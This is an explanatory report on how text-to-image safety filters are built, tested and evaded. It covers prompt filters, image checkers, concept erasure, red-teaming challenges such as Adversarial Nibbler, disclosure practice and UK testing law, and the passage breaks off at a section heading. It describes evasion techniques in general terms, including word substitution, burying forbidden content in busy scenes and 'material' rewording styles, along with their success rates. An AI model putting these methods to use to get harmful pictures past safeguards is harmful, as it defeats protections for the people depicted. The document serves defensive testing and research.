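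OpenAI warned that without safeguards, the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could make fake pictures of real people more convincing. One category in its tests included fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but also religious satire and other subjects, so the results don't isolate those depictions. The model's two versions would have shown users a violating picture for 1.64% and 1.53% of the prompts in that category, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference.

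### Satire, news and ordinary portraits

Stricter filters on descriptions would also block legitimate pictures. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the 2025 policy in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on the reservoirsamples newsletter. She argued that companies notice the harm a picture might do more readily than the jokes, ideas and uses lost when a system refuses. She also didn't want OpenAI to decide who was important enough to protect, so it let people opt out.

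In the Biscuit example, if the provider refused every request for a cat on a railway platform, a third of the pictures it prevented would have shown some other cat. If it refused only requests that also mentioned the cap, that share would fall to about 5%, but it would miss the half of Biscuit's platform pictures in which he isn't wearing the cap. Descriptions of people can overlap much more. A filter that treated "a professional basketball player" as a request for LeBron James would block pictures of every other player.

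Researchers don't agree on whether a lookalike should count as a violation. The training data for *InGuard*, a filter that works inside the generator, includes requests for characters that share features with a protected one. One describes a round blue robot animal without ears, which resembles the cartoon character Doraemon. *InGuard* labels such requests harmless. Under the method of He and colleagues, the same request would count as a failure if the judge recognised Doraemon in the picture.

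Rewriting a prompt instead of refusing it still gives some users a picture they can use. Someone who wanted a plumber for a children's poster may be happy with one who doesn't look like Mario. But a cartoon mocking a president needs to show the president, so replacing the name with "a political leader" ruins the joke. News illustrations have the same problem.

The objection is therefore strong against blocking descriptions of people in general, but much weaker against blocking sexual pictures of real people, because a filter can refuse those and still allow political cartoons. Realistic political fakes are harder to rule on. OpenAI's current wording seems to allow an obvious caricature of a politician under arrest and prohibit a convincing photograph of the same scene, but a prompt doesn't always reveal which one the generator will produce.

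## From 2022: checking the finished picture

An image checker is well suited to countering word substitution because changing the wording of a prompt doesn't hide what is in the picture. It also covers prompts that weren't meant to evade the filter, such as the request for "a famous pop-star" that led an early version of DALL·E 3 to draw a real pop star. But the provider spends computing power on pictures that no user will see, and the checker has to recognise everything the rules forbid.

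### Stable Diffusion's filter

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022 with an image checker that its developers had added three days earlier and had not documented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out how the checker operated from the published code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The checker uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into an embedding, then calculates its cosine similarity to 17 fixed embeddings, each of which stands for a forbidden concept and has its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black square.

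The method needs no new classifier, because CLIP places pictures near the words that describe them. A provider that forbids cats could embed the word "cat" once and compare every picture with it. Stable Diffusion's filter also had three "special care" concepts. If a picture was close to one of these, the filter only lowered the thresholds for the other 17 concepts, which made it more likely to block the picture.

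The code contained the embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact words for 15 of the 17 concepts and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children. Nothing on the list concerned violence or gore, so the filter let through violent pictures, including some of children. Users did not need to replace "blood" with "red liquid" to get bloody pictures past this filter.

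The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit material. Because the words were hidden, anyone who built an app on Stable Diffusion could easily assume that the filter covered violence and add no check of their own.

The filter also missed sexual content when it was only one detail in a busy scene. In the two-number embeddings from earlier, a close-up of a cat might sit at (12, 5), which scores 0.92 against "cat", above a threshold of 0.8. A furnished room with a cat in the corner might sit at (5, 12), which scores 0.38. Both pictures contain a whole cat, but the second mostly shows furniture. One of the prompts that Rando and colleagues tried added harmless surroundings to a forbidden subject and got past the filter about half the time.

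Some of its false alarms were odd. When Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". A filter built on CLIP inherits CLIP's accidental associations, and CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts.

Later checkers are better. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three checkers against labels that two people had agreed on for 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter matched the labels 59.0% of the time, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%. Stable Diffusion's filter looks only for sexual content and would miss any other kinds of unsafe picture in the sample, so its low score may be due to this narrow scope as much as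 to its method.

### Training the DALL·E 3 image classifier

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI trained a classifier to detect pictures with nudity or sexual content, which it calls racy. It left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained a small model to turn the encoder's output into a safety score. The difficulty was getting enough correctly labelled pictures.

To train the classifier, OpenAI first labelled the prompts with its text moderation service and gave each picture the label of its prompt. This went wrong because unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures. In the cat example, if a request for a cat produced an empty windowsill, the classifier would learn that windowsills are forbidden. Substitution causes the opposite error. A picture of a cat made from "a small whiskered pet" would be labelled "safe", so the classifier would learn to repeat the same text-filter mistakes it is supposed to catch.

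Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI ran them through a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. The service also classifies each picture as racy or not, but OpenAI found that classification unreliable for its purposes. OpenAI therefore ranked the pictures by score, had people check 1,024 of them spread across the ranking, and used the results to choose the score at which to change a label.

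That left pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI took 100,000 acceptable pictures and 100,000 racy ones, and pasted a racy picture into a random region covering 20% of each acceptable one. This alone would have taught the classifier to look for pasted rectangles, so OpenAI made a second copy of each acceptable picture with another acceptable picture pasted into the same place. The two copies differed only in the content of the rectangle.

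In the last change, OpenAI ran the classifier on three overlapping squares of each picture and kept the highest score. Previously, the classifier had checked only a square from the middle, which cut off the ends of wide or tall pictures.

The table follows the classifier through these changes. The 64 hard pictures were all racy, many of them only in a small region.

| Version of the classifier | Hard pictures caught, out of 64 | Racy pictures from early users caught | False alarms on a separate test |
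|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 (1.6%) | 73.5% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Labels cleaned | 24 (37.5%) | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More cleaned data | 31 (48.4%) | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Cut-and-paste pictures added | 41 (64.1%) | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three squares examined | 50 (78.1%) | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Cleaner labels account for 24 of the 49 extra pictures caught. The cut-and-paste pictures added ten more on the hard set and none on the early users' pictures, as one would expect from a fix for small regions. Examining three squares caught nine more when added last, but only one more when OpenAI tried it on the first version, which apparently could not recognise a small offensive region even when it was in view.

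With only 64 pictures, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be between about 67% and 87%. If OpenAI picked these 64 because an early classifier had missed them, that selection also made the starting figure of 1.6% low. False alarms matter more for ordinary users, and a rate of 10.4% would be far too high on everyday traffic, though the test set may have contained many borderline pictures.

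When the classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI could send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 instead of discarding the request. The prompt went back with an instruction to use the classifier during generation, steering each step away from whatever had raised the score. A user who had asked for something harmless, such as a picnic, could then get a picture instead of a refusal. On a set of prompts likely to produce suggestive pictures by accident, the launch version produced them 0.7% of the time.

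Small details remain hard for checkers. *VModA* (2025) describes a picture of a frightening character with some blood on its head. Other methods passed it, but the paper's own method caught it by zooming in on parts of the picture. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) tested such details systematically in *SafetyPairs*. They used an editing program to remove only the offending feature, such as an insulting gesture, from each unsafe picture. This gave them 1,510 pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, which they checked by hand.

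They then gave general-purpose models each picture with a written policy and asked whether the picture violated it. No model was right more than 76% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4o caught 39.2% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The most common mistake was to call both pictures in a pair safe. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI now monitors its image system with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. But the tested models had the same difficulty as Stable Diffusion's filter. Helbling and colleagues found that a model with a CLIP encoder made more errors on pairs whose embeddings were closer together.

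### Removing a concept from the generator

A provider could try to remove the need for a checker by leaving cats, for example, out of the training pictures so that the generator can't draw them. Rando and colleagues thought this would probably work much better than any filter on the output. But OpenAI found that women appeared in a disproportionate share of the pictures its sexual-content filter removed from the training data, so for DALL·E 3 it loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. Retraining a large model each time a provider adds a rule is also expensive.

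Researchers have therefore developed ways to remove a concept from a finished model, which they call concept erasure. Many of these methods, as *VisualErase* (2026) explains, redirect text about the target towards something else, so that "cat" might produce a dog or an empty room. One common approach trains the model towards this prediction:

New prediction for "cat" = u − γ × (c − u)

Here c is the original model's prediction for "cat", u is its prediction with no prompt, and γ sets the strength. Suppose whiskers score 10 in c and 2 in u, and γ is 1. The new score is 2 − (10 − 2) = −6, so the word "cat" now pushes the picture away from whiskers. This works much like the negative prompt described earlier, except that the change is stored in the model.

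The training changes how the model responds to the word "cat" and phrases close to it, but it may barely affect whether "whiskered" and "pet" still produce a picture of a cat. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) measured how often a removed object came back. They removed 79 everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used a classifier to check whether the object still appeared in the pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed it, for the three most effective methods they tested.

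| Removal method | Object named | Synonym | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| ESD | 10.3% | 17.9% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 9.5% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

MACE almost eliminated the objects when prompts named them, but they still appeared in nearly 30% of pictures when prompts used long descriptions instead. The same descriptions had produced the objects 76.8% of the time on the original model, so removal still had a large effect. UCE was the weakest of the three methods when the prompt named the object and the strongest when it used a long description, so a test that only names the object can rank the methods in the wrong order.

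The results were worse for sexual, violent and other unsafe content. Long descriptions of such content produced unsafe pictures 39.4% of the time on the original model and 29.3% after ESD, the best method on that measure. The celebrity test was not very informative because the original Stable Diffusion rarely drew the right person from a description.

Users can also get around the removal of a category by naming something specific within it. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) removed "vehicle" and then asked for cars, buses and other specific vehicles, with and without details such as a colour. With each of six removal methods, 92% to 95% of the pictures showed a vehicle, compared with 96% before removal. In another example, the edited models no longer drew a bird when asked for "a bird", but did when asked for "a red bird". Removing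 an object's variants one after another worked better than removing them all at once, though the list of variants can become as long as any blocklist.

Removal also damages neighbouring concepts. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, removed "cat" and tested both "kitten", which should disappear, and "tiger", which should not. Across ten objects, the most thorough method, Receler, cut the target from 86.5% of pictures to 8.1% and its synonyms from 90.2% to 20%. But it also cut lookalikes, which should have survived, from 85.0% to 65.4%. UCE kept lookalikes at 82.7% but left synonyms at 68.3%. Saha and colleagues found that after they removed "bench", a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird.

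*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tried to cover more wordings without harming neighbouring concepts. A language model writes many phrases for the target, and training uses random blends of their embeddings. For example, an equal blend of "cat" at (10, 0) and "kitten" at (12, 5) gives (11, 2.5), which matches no phrase on the list. The method also trains on reference pictures at several scales, because pictures used carelessly can make a model forget unrelated things with a similar shape. It did better than earlier methods at both aims. But a blend always lies between its source phrases, so a description far from all of them could still get through.

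Removal is also not necessarily permanent. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether a concept stays removed when someone trains the model further. This matters most for downloadable models, because users can retrain them. Users can also delete an image checker from the code.

### Flour, paint and other lookalikes

A heap of flour can look like a drug, and spilled red paint can look like blood. An image checker given only the picture may be unable to tell them apart, however good it is. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) define a picture as ambiguous when it has at least two plausible readings, one of them unsafe, and no visible detail settles which is right. Their examples include supplements that could be illegal drugs. They trained a small model to flag pictures it can't resolve, which is sensible for an assistant advising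 someone about a photograph, but an image checker still has to either show the picture or withhold it.

One answer is to base the rules on what viewers perceive. White powder in a generated picture is just pixels, whether the prompt said flour or cocaine, and a viewer who never sees the prompt will react to what the picture looks like. If a picture of "red paint" is as upsetting as one of blood, calling it paint hasn't protected viewers. This rule also makes substitution pointless, because renaming the blood doesn't change whether the picture is allowed. But it can block pictures for people who meant what they wrote, such as a baker or someone illustrating a painting accident. The provider must also decide whose perception counts, since a nurse and a child may see different things in the same red stain.

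The opposing view is that rules should follow what is depicted, as they do when a film uses fake blood or a cookery book shows a floury table. This would protect the baker, but the checker would need evidence that the powder is flour, and if the picture is ambiguous, the only evidence is the prompt. The provider would then be trusting words that the user may have chosen to disguise the request.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for a picture of flour on a table, and 20 of them want a picture of a drug. Of the 980 honest requests, 5%, or 49, happen to produce a picture that could pass for one of a drug. The other 20 people word their prompts carefully and get 15 such pictures. A rule based on what the picture looks like blocks all 64, including the 49 from honest users, while a rule based on the stated subject blocks none of them.

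Which error is worse depends on why the rule exists. Gore is forbidden mainly because of its effect on viewers, so what they perceive is the better guide, at least for pictures that most people would take for a real wound. A picture of white powder does little harm even if some viewers misread it, and blocking 49 bakers to stop 15 such pictures doesn't seem worthwhile. Unlike a moderator of ordinary photographs, a provider can also change the scene. If the prompt says flour, the system can add a rolling pin and a labelled bag, so that even someone who wanted a picture of a drug gets a baking scene, which a baker can still use.

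Some harmful pictures pass under either rule. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) studies harmless-looking pictures that appear to be evidence for false claims. For example, a photograph of an empty shop shelf contains nothing forbidden and depicts what it seems to, but it misleads people when someone posts it as proof of a food shortage that never happened.

### How the layers combine

Since every layer misses something, what matters to the provider is how often all of them fail together. Suppose 40% of the substituted prompts for cats pass the prompt filter, 50% of those produce a cat, and the image checker misses 10% of the cats. The chance that a single try succeeds is:

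0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%

Of every 100 tries, the prompt filter blocks 60, the generator fails to draw a cat in 20, and the image checker stops 18, leaving two that succeed. But a determined user will try more than once. If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
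| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

The calculation relies on independence in two ways. Within a single try, the 10% has to be the checker's miss rate for cats from prompts that passed the filter. Testing the checker on ordinary cat pictures may give a lower rate, because substituted prompts tend to produce odd or half-hidden cats. If the checker misses 30% of those, each try succeeds 6% of the time instead of 2%.

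Tries by the same person are not independent either. Someone who submits one wording 50 times may get the same result from the prompt filter every time. In that case, 60% of such users never succeed, while the other 40% have a 5% chance on each try and a 92% chance over 50. The overall success rate is 37%, well below the 64% expected if tries were independent. A user who learns from refusals does better. If it takes ten tries to find a wording that always passes the filter, and the remaining 40 tries each have a 5% chance, the total rises to about 90%.

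Limiting repeated attempts therefore matters a lot. Allowing five tries instead of 50 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 64% to about 10%. To get the same result with 50 tries, the provider would have to cut the share of cats the image checker misses from 10% to about 1%, which is far harder.

A flat limit would annoy honest users, who often make dozens of versions of a picture, so counting refusals is fairer. In the example, the prompt filter and the image checker together stop 78% of the evader's tries. If the provider suspends an account at its fifth refusal, the evader has about a 12% chance of getting a picture of a cat before then. An honest user whose prompts are wrongly refused 1% of the time has less than one chance in 5,000 of reaching five refusals in 50 tries.

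That last figure also assumes that false alarms are independent, but they cluster around particular subjects. Rockwell, who wanted a picture of a placenta from Midjourney, could have reached five refusals in a few minutes. Anyone who can open new accounts can easily get around the limit. It also doesn't help once a successful wording is circulating, because each person who copies it needs only a few tries.

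## How testers probe for substitution

Limiting repeated attempts does little once a successful wording is circulating, so a provider does better to find the wording before its users do. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to fix the failures. A single prompt that gets through shows only that the filter is imperfect, so a useful test also identifies which stage failed, how often it fails, and how many innocent requests the fix would block.

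### Testing the cat filter step by step

The tester starts by writing the rule in enough detail that two people would apply it the same way. "No cats" is too vague. The provider might decide that the rule covers domestic cats in photographs, paintings and cartoons but allows tigers and toy cats. Without that decision, the judges would later disagree about a lifelike toy.

The tester then chooses 20 varied scenes where someone might plausibly want a cat, such as a windowsill, a barn and a bookshop. If the generator tends to add cats to windowsill scenes by default, a test using only windowsills would exaggerate how well vague descriptions work.

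For each scene, the tester writes three prompts that differ only in the words for the animal or object. If the rule bans cats, the direct prompt might ask for "a cat asleep on a windowsill", the reworded one for "a small whiskered pet", and the innocent one for something the rule allows. The direct prompts show whether the filter works at all, and the innocent ones measure over-blocking. Some of the innocent prompts should be close to the banned subject, such as a toy cat or a rabbit with pointed ears, because even a poor filter will seldom block something unrelated, such as a teapot.

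The tester runs each prompt five times, because results vary between runs. That makes 300 runs, 100 of each type. For every run, the tester records which stage refused. The provider's staff can read this in the logs, while outsiders have to infer it from error codes or response times, as Villa and colleagues did with DALL·E. Staff should also keep the pictures that the image checker blocks, or they can't tell whether the blocks were correct.

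Finally, people label the pictures without seeing the prompts, so that the word "rabbit" doesn't influence them. Two people label each picture, and a third settles any disagreement. Automatic labeling is cheaper, but the tester first has to check it against human labels.

Here are some invented results.

| Outcome | Direct | Reworded | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter refused | 96 | 20 | 9 |
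| Image checker blocked the picture | 3 | 45 | 4 |
| User saw a picture without a cat | 1 | 20 | 87 |
| User saw a cat | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Rewording cut the prompt filter's refusals from 96 to 20. If all 45 of the blocked pictures in that column showed cats, the generator drew 60 cats and the image checker caught 75% of them. The prompt filter is therefore the weak stage, although the checker needs work too. Only three cats from the direct prompts reached the checker, too few for a comparison. The tester can get more by running the direct prompts again with the prompt filter off. If the checker then catches 95% of the cats, rewording must also be producing cats that are harder to recognise.

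The system wrongly refused 13 of the 100 innocent runs. But those runs came from only 20 prompts, so the prompt filter's nine refusals might come from just two prompts, one refused all five times and the other four times. The 15 visible cats could also have come from a few prompts or many. If three prompts worked every time, users could share them and reliably get a cat. If 15 prompts worked once each, luck played a larger part, and limiting repeated attempts would help more.

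Suppose the provider retrains the prompt filter on descriptions of cats, because adding "whiskered" to a blocklist would be quick but would miss "a purring mouser". Someone who hasn't seen the original rewordings then writes 20 new ones, and the tester runs them through both versions of the system. Each figure in the next table is out of 100 runs.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
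| Cats shown, original rewordings | 15 | 2 |
| Cats shown, new rewordings | 16 | 11 |
| Innocent requests refused | 13 | 19 |

The fix seems to have removed 87% of the failures on the original prompts, but it removed only 31% on the new ones. Most of the apparent improvement was specific to the original prompts. The fix also blocked six more innocent requests in every hundred. Once developers use the new wordings to improve the filter, they need another set for the next retest.

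### Adversarial Nibbler

Providers' staff share their company's assumptions about how people will misuse its product. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge meant to find what those staff overlook. The challenge asked for "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which look safe but produce harmful pictures. These include deliberate substitutions as well as innocent requests that go wrong.

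The first round ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. Those who found a harmful picture then reported how the prompt worked, what plain wording would describe the picture, what kind of harm it showed and which group of people it targeted. In the cat example, the plain wording for "a small whiskered pet" would be "a cat". Pairs like that could help a provider train a filter.

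Five professional raters checked each submission. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and the organisers multiplied the total by a score for variety. This discouraged people from repeating the same trick.

In all, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of a prompt and a picture. One participant tried more than 7,000 prompts and supplied over a third of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a random sample of that person's entries. Participants said they had deliberately used a lookalike in only 210 submissions, about 14%. For half the submissions, they could not name any method.

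Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' verdicts on the submitted prompts with those of a group of automatic text classifiers.

| | Classifiers: safe | Classifiers: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 43.9% | 8.6% |
| People: unsafe | 32.8% | 14.8% |

The classifiers caught fewer than a third of the prompts that human raters considered unsafe. Coded language and lookalikes were among the kinds of prompt they missed most often. The gap between the classifiers and the raters is probably somewhat smaller than these results suggest. A prompt counted as unsafe unless at least three of the five raters called it safe, so each unsure rater made an "unsafe" label more likely. The raters also judged the picture, and a disturbing picture may have made them more suspicious of the words.

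People and classifiers agreed on 86.3% of the pictures, a much higher rate than for the prompts. The image classifiers missed about 14% of the pictures that people considered unsafe, whereas the text classifiers missed 69% of such prompts. This supports checking the finished picture, although the missed pictures still made up nearly a tenth of all submissions.

Participants and raters also disagreed with each other. Raters considered 29% of the pictures safe, though participants had submitted them all as harmful. Participants marked 407 submissions as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters saw stereotypes in only three. The two counts were close for sexual pictures, at 821 and 769. The challenge had asked for safe prompts that produced harmful pictures. The published figures imply that most raters found the prompt safe but did not find the picture safe in about 470 submissions,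 or 31%.

Some of the disagreement may come from where people live. Judging by visits to the website, about 58% of participants were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America, with almost none in Africa. Because participants were anonymous, we can't tell from the first round whether people in different regions found different failures. In that round, the generators represented African and Asian landmarks less well than European and North American ones. Participants also found pictures that broke religious customs, and phrases that sound harmless but have another meaning in one culture. A rater from elsewhere could easily miss these, and Quaye and colleagues did not have trained raters in every region. They later worked with local groups to recruit participants in sub-Saharan Africa.

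### What experts, volunteers and programs find

Expert testers can study one system in depth, holding long conversations with it and changing their plan after each refusal. For the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) first tested the model internally to learn what it could do, then asked vetted outsiders to explore a list of priority topics and try to get around the safeguards. But a list of priorities steers testers towards problems the company already suspects. Quaye and colleagues also object that private testing hides failures from other researchers and gives the public no say in where the limits should be.

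Volunteers are better at finding problems that nobody listed. In 56% of the Nibbler submissions, participants reported either no particular method or one that the organisers had not thought of. Their written explanations describe some of these methods, including negation that the generators ignored and vague phrases that exposed a generator's assumptions. But volunteers choose what to look for, and more than half of their submissions were sexual pictures, which may reflect the volunteers' interests as much as the generators' faults. They also submitted only what they considered failures, so the submissions can't be used to estimate how often a generator fails.

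Automated testing can cover far more prompts than manual testing, and a provider can repeat it after every change to a filter. However, an automated search finds only what its designers set it up to reward. SneakyPrompt got past a filter by replacing "cat" with "glucose", but few people would think of asking for a cat that way. A program that replaces single words would also never produce a description that a child might think of, such as "the grinning animal that Alice meets in a tree".

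OpenAI combined the approaches by turning thousands of its outside testers' conversations into automated tests. These measure whether the system produces a forbidden picture and whether it refuses an acceptable request. They are good for checking that old faults haven't returned but less good at finding new ones, because the testers wrote each message in response to the safeguards of the time. If a new filter refuses at a different point, a person would try something else, but the recorded conversation continues unchanged.

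### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. *Deployment safety*, a web page that collects OpenAI's test reports, lists a system card for the model that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. The September card for Images 2.5 shows how much detail OpenAI gives. It breaks the results down into nine policy areas. For one version of the model, the share of pictures that violated policy ranged from zero for extremism to 2.86% for a category covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The zero is limited evidence, because the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts.

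OpenAI ran the same prompts on Images 2.0 and compared the results with McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the two systems gave different outcomes. Suppose the provider's retrained cat filter stops eight prompts that used to produce cats and lets through one it used to stop. If the retraining had made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 4% of the time. The 12 differences OpenAI marked as statistically significant were all in how many prompts led to a safe picture or a block, not in how many violating pictures a user would have seen.

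The card gives no separate figure for substitution, and none for over-blocking because the test included no innocent prompts. The equivalent in the cat test would be publishing the direct and reworded columns without the innocent one. OpenAI measured wrongful refusals in its tests of GPT-4o, so it has a way to produce the over-blocking figure.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) covers an image generator that the company released in February. The company reports that it used a range of evaluations and red teaming to improve the model and inform its decisions. Its page for the model, which it also calls Nano Banana 2, lists content safety, child safety and representation as subjects of the tests. These statements don't include a failure rate to compare with OpenAI's.

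Providers have published least about child safety, where the law makes outside testing hardest. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on the classifier's performance in offline and online tests and across demographic groups, and on trials by early partners. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move in a field where platforms had depended on a few classifiers that outsiders could not assess.

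### Pictures that testers may not make

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, as Rodriguez and colleagues note. In the UK, creating them is also illegal, and the law covers AI-generated images, according to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A tester therefore can't legally run the cat procedure on this subject and count the pictures that get through, even with a good motive.

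Testers can probe for substitution without producing harmful images. They can send text to the prompt filter with the generator switched off and record only whether the filter refuses, but this doesn't show what the generator would have drawn. They can also run the whole system on a harmless rule, such as the ban on cats, to learn how well it handles descriptions in general, but a system that recognises disguised cats may still miss disguised abuse. Testers can't multiply the failure rates of separately tested stages to get an overall rate, since the failures may not be independent.

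The UK has legislated to allow some direct testing. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) proposed a legal defence for testing AI models for child sexual abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson was the Home Office minister taking the Crime and Policing Bill through the House of Lords. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (DWF, 2026), a law firm's briefing.

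The defence lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to possess image generators adapted for abuse images, for purposes such as finding out what the generators can do, so it does not protect testers automatically. The government's factsheet, published in May, names no organisation with that permission. Making or possessing such a generator is a new offence under the Act, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August, the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed that offence as not in force, but the existing ban on making the images already applies. Anyone in the UK who wants to test directly should assume that it is illegal until they confirm that regulations are in force and cover their organisation.

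Some tests are unethical even where they are legal. A tester who checks whether descriptions can produce sexual pictures of a celebrity would be making the pictures that the rule is meant to prevent. The tester can learn much of the same information from harmless pictures, by measuring separately how often a description produces a recognisable person and how often the filters catch forbidden scenes with invented adults.

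### Reviewers, disclosure and withheld prompts

Judging the pictures for Nibbler took roughly 630 hours, based on five ratings for each of 1,518 submissions at about five minutes per rating. If the 14 raters shared the work equally, each spent about 45 hours on it, and much of what they saw was sexual or violent. Quaye and colleagues hired trained professionals with access to support because they considered it unethical to make participants check one another's submissions. They also encouraged participants to choose which kinds of harm they were willing to look into.

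A tester can reduce exposure by blurring the pictures at first and by using fewer raters. If two people label each picture and a third sees only the 20% on which they disagree, each picture needs an average of 2.2 viewings instead of five. For a set the size of Nibbler's, that would be about 3,300 viewings instead of 7,600. Using fewer raters works less well for subjects such as stereotypes, where Quaye and colleagues wanted to know how many raters objected as well as what the majority thought.

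Outsiders who find a fault usually tell the provider before the public. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports a way around ChatGPT's image safeguards. The security company discovered the problem on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. The 22 days between telling OpenAI and publishing may be enough to add a rule, but they leave little time to retrain a classifier and retest it on new wording. A provider can reproduce the failure, and so act faster, if the report includes the exact prompts, the date, the model version and the number of tries.

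Those prompts don't belong in the public version. Anyone could copy them, and they might also work on a product from another company that uses the same generator and may not know about the problem. Publishing a prompt also makes it useless as a test, since the provider can block its exact words without fixing the underlying fault.

When testers withhold their prompts, other researchers can't check whether the pictures broke the rules or whether the fix worked, so they have to trust the tester or ask for private access. Quaye and colleagues compromised by releasing the Nibbler prompts without breaking down the results by model, partly to avoid advertising the weaknesses of particular systems. They also left out the breakdown because the companies could change their models and filters during the challenge, so a ranking might have compared different versions without anyone knowing.

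## 2024 to 2026: why reported success rates range from 74% to zero

Testers withhold their prompts, so outsiders often have only the published success rates, and two studies from 2026 report very different ones. In April, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, reported that plain rewording succeeded up to 74.47% of the time. In September, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, retested three published attacks on DALL·E 3, including one that replaces sensitive words with ordinary phrases, and found that all three failed every time.

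| | April study, Stable Diffusion | April study, commercial services | RISE's retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 | Gemini, Sora, Grok, Qwen | DALL·E 3 |
| Content | Nudity, violence and similar | Whatever suited each style of rewording | Female nudity |
| Tries | Four pictures per prompt | 150 attempts per style | Varied by method |
| Judge | Three automatic checkers | Not specified | Each method's own judge, then people |
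| Highest success rate | 74.47% | 74.00% | 0% |

### Where the 74% comes from

Mustafa and colleagues wrote prompts by hand in five styles. Three put the forbidden subject in an artistic, educational or fashion setting, one described it as an object made of a harmless material, and one added a threatening detail to an innocent story. The material style worked best on every system.

The 74% figure comes from an old version of Stable Diffusion, listed as 1.4 in the paper's text and 1.5 in its table. An attempt counted as a success if an automatic checker rated at least one of four pictures unsafe. For the material style, the success rate was 74.47% with a checker called Q16. With only one picture per prompt, it was 54.95% with Q16 and 43.71% with another checker, MHSC.

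The third checker, Stable Diffusion's own image filter, gave a success rate of 73.55%. If a success means that the filter flagged a picture as unsafe, as it does with the other two checkers, then it would have blocked those pictures for anyone who had it switched on.

The results for commercial services are more relevant to ordinary users.

| Service | Material style | Other four styles |
|---|---|---|
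| Gemini | 71.33% | 50.00–62.00% |
| Sora | 74.00% | 49.33–66.67% |
| Grok | 73.67% | 54.00–69.33% |
| Qwen | 69.33% | 51.33–59.67% |

Four of the 20 underlying figures can't come from 150 attempts. For example, Grok's 73.67% would require 110.5 successes. All four would fit 300 attempts, or the average of two people's counts, but the paper mentions neither. It also omits Grok from its list of tested models and doesn't date the tests. In the Stable Diffusion results, the published averages for all five styles are lower than the columns they summarise, in one case by ten percentage points. That error understates the attacks' success, so it doesn't suggest exaggeration, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

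The way the team judged the commercial pictures matters more. Mustafa and colleagues say they relied on existing checkers and on inspection, and they report no measure of how well people's judgments agreed. Suppose someone asks the provider that forbids cats for a picture of a marble statue of a cat. An automatic checker may well detect a cat, but the provider's rule may not cover statues. OpenAI's ban on erotic and extremely violent content similarly has exceptions for some artistic, educational, historical and news contexts, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Some of the April successes may therefore be pictures that the provider allows.

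### The three methods that fell to zero

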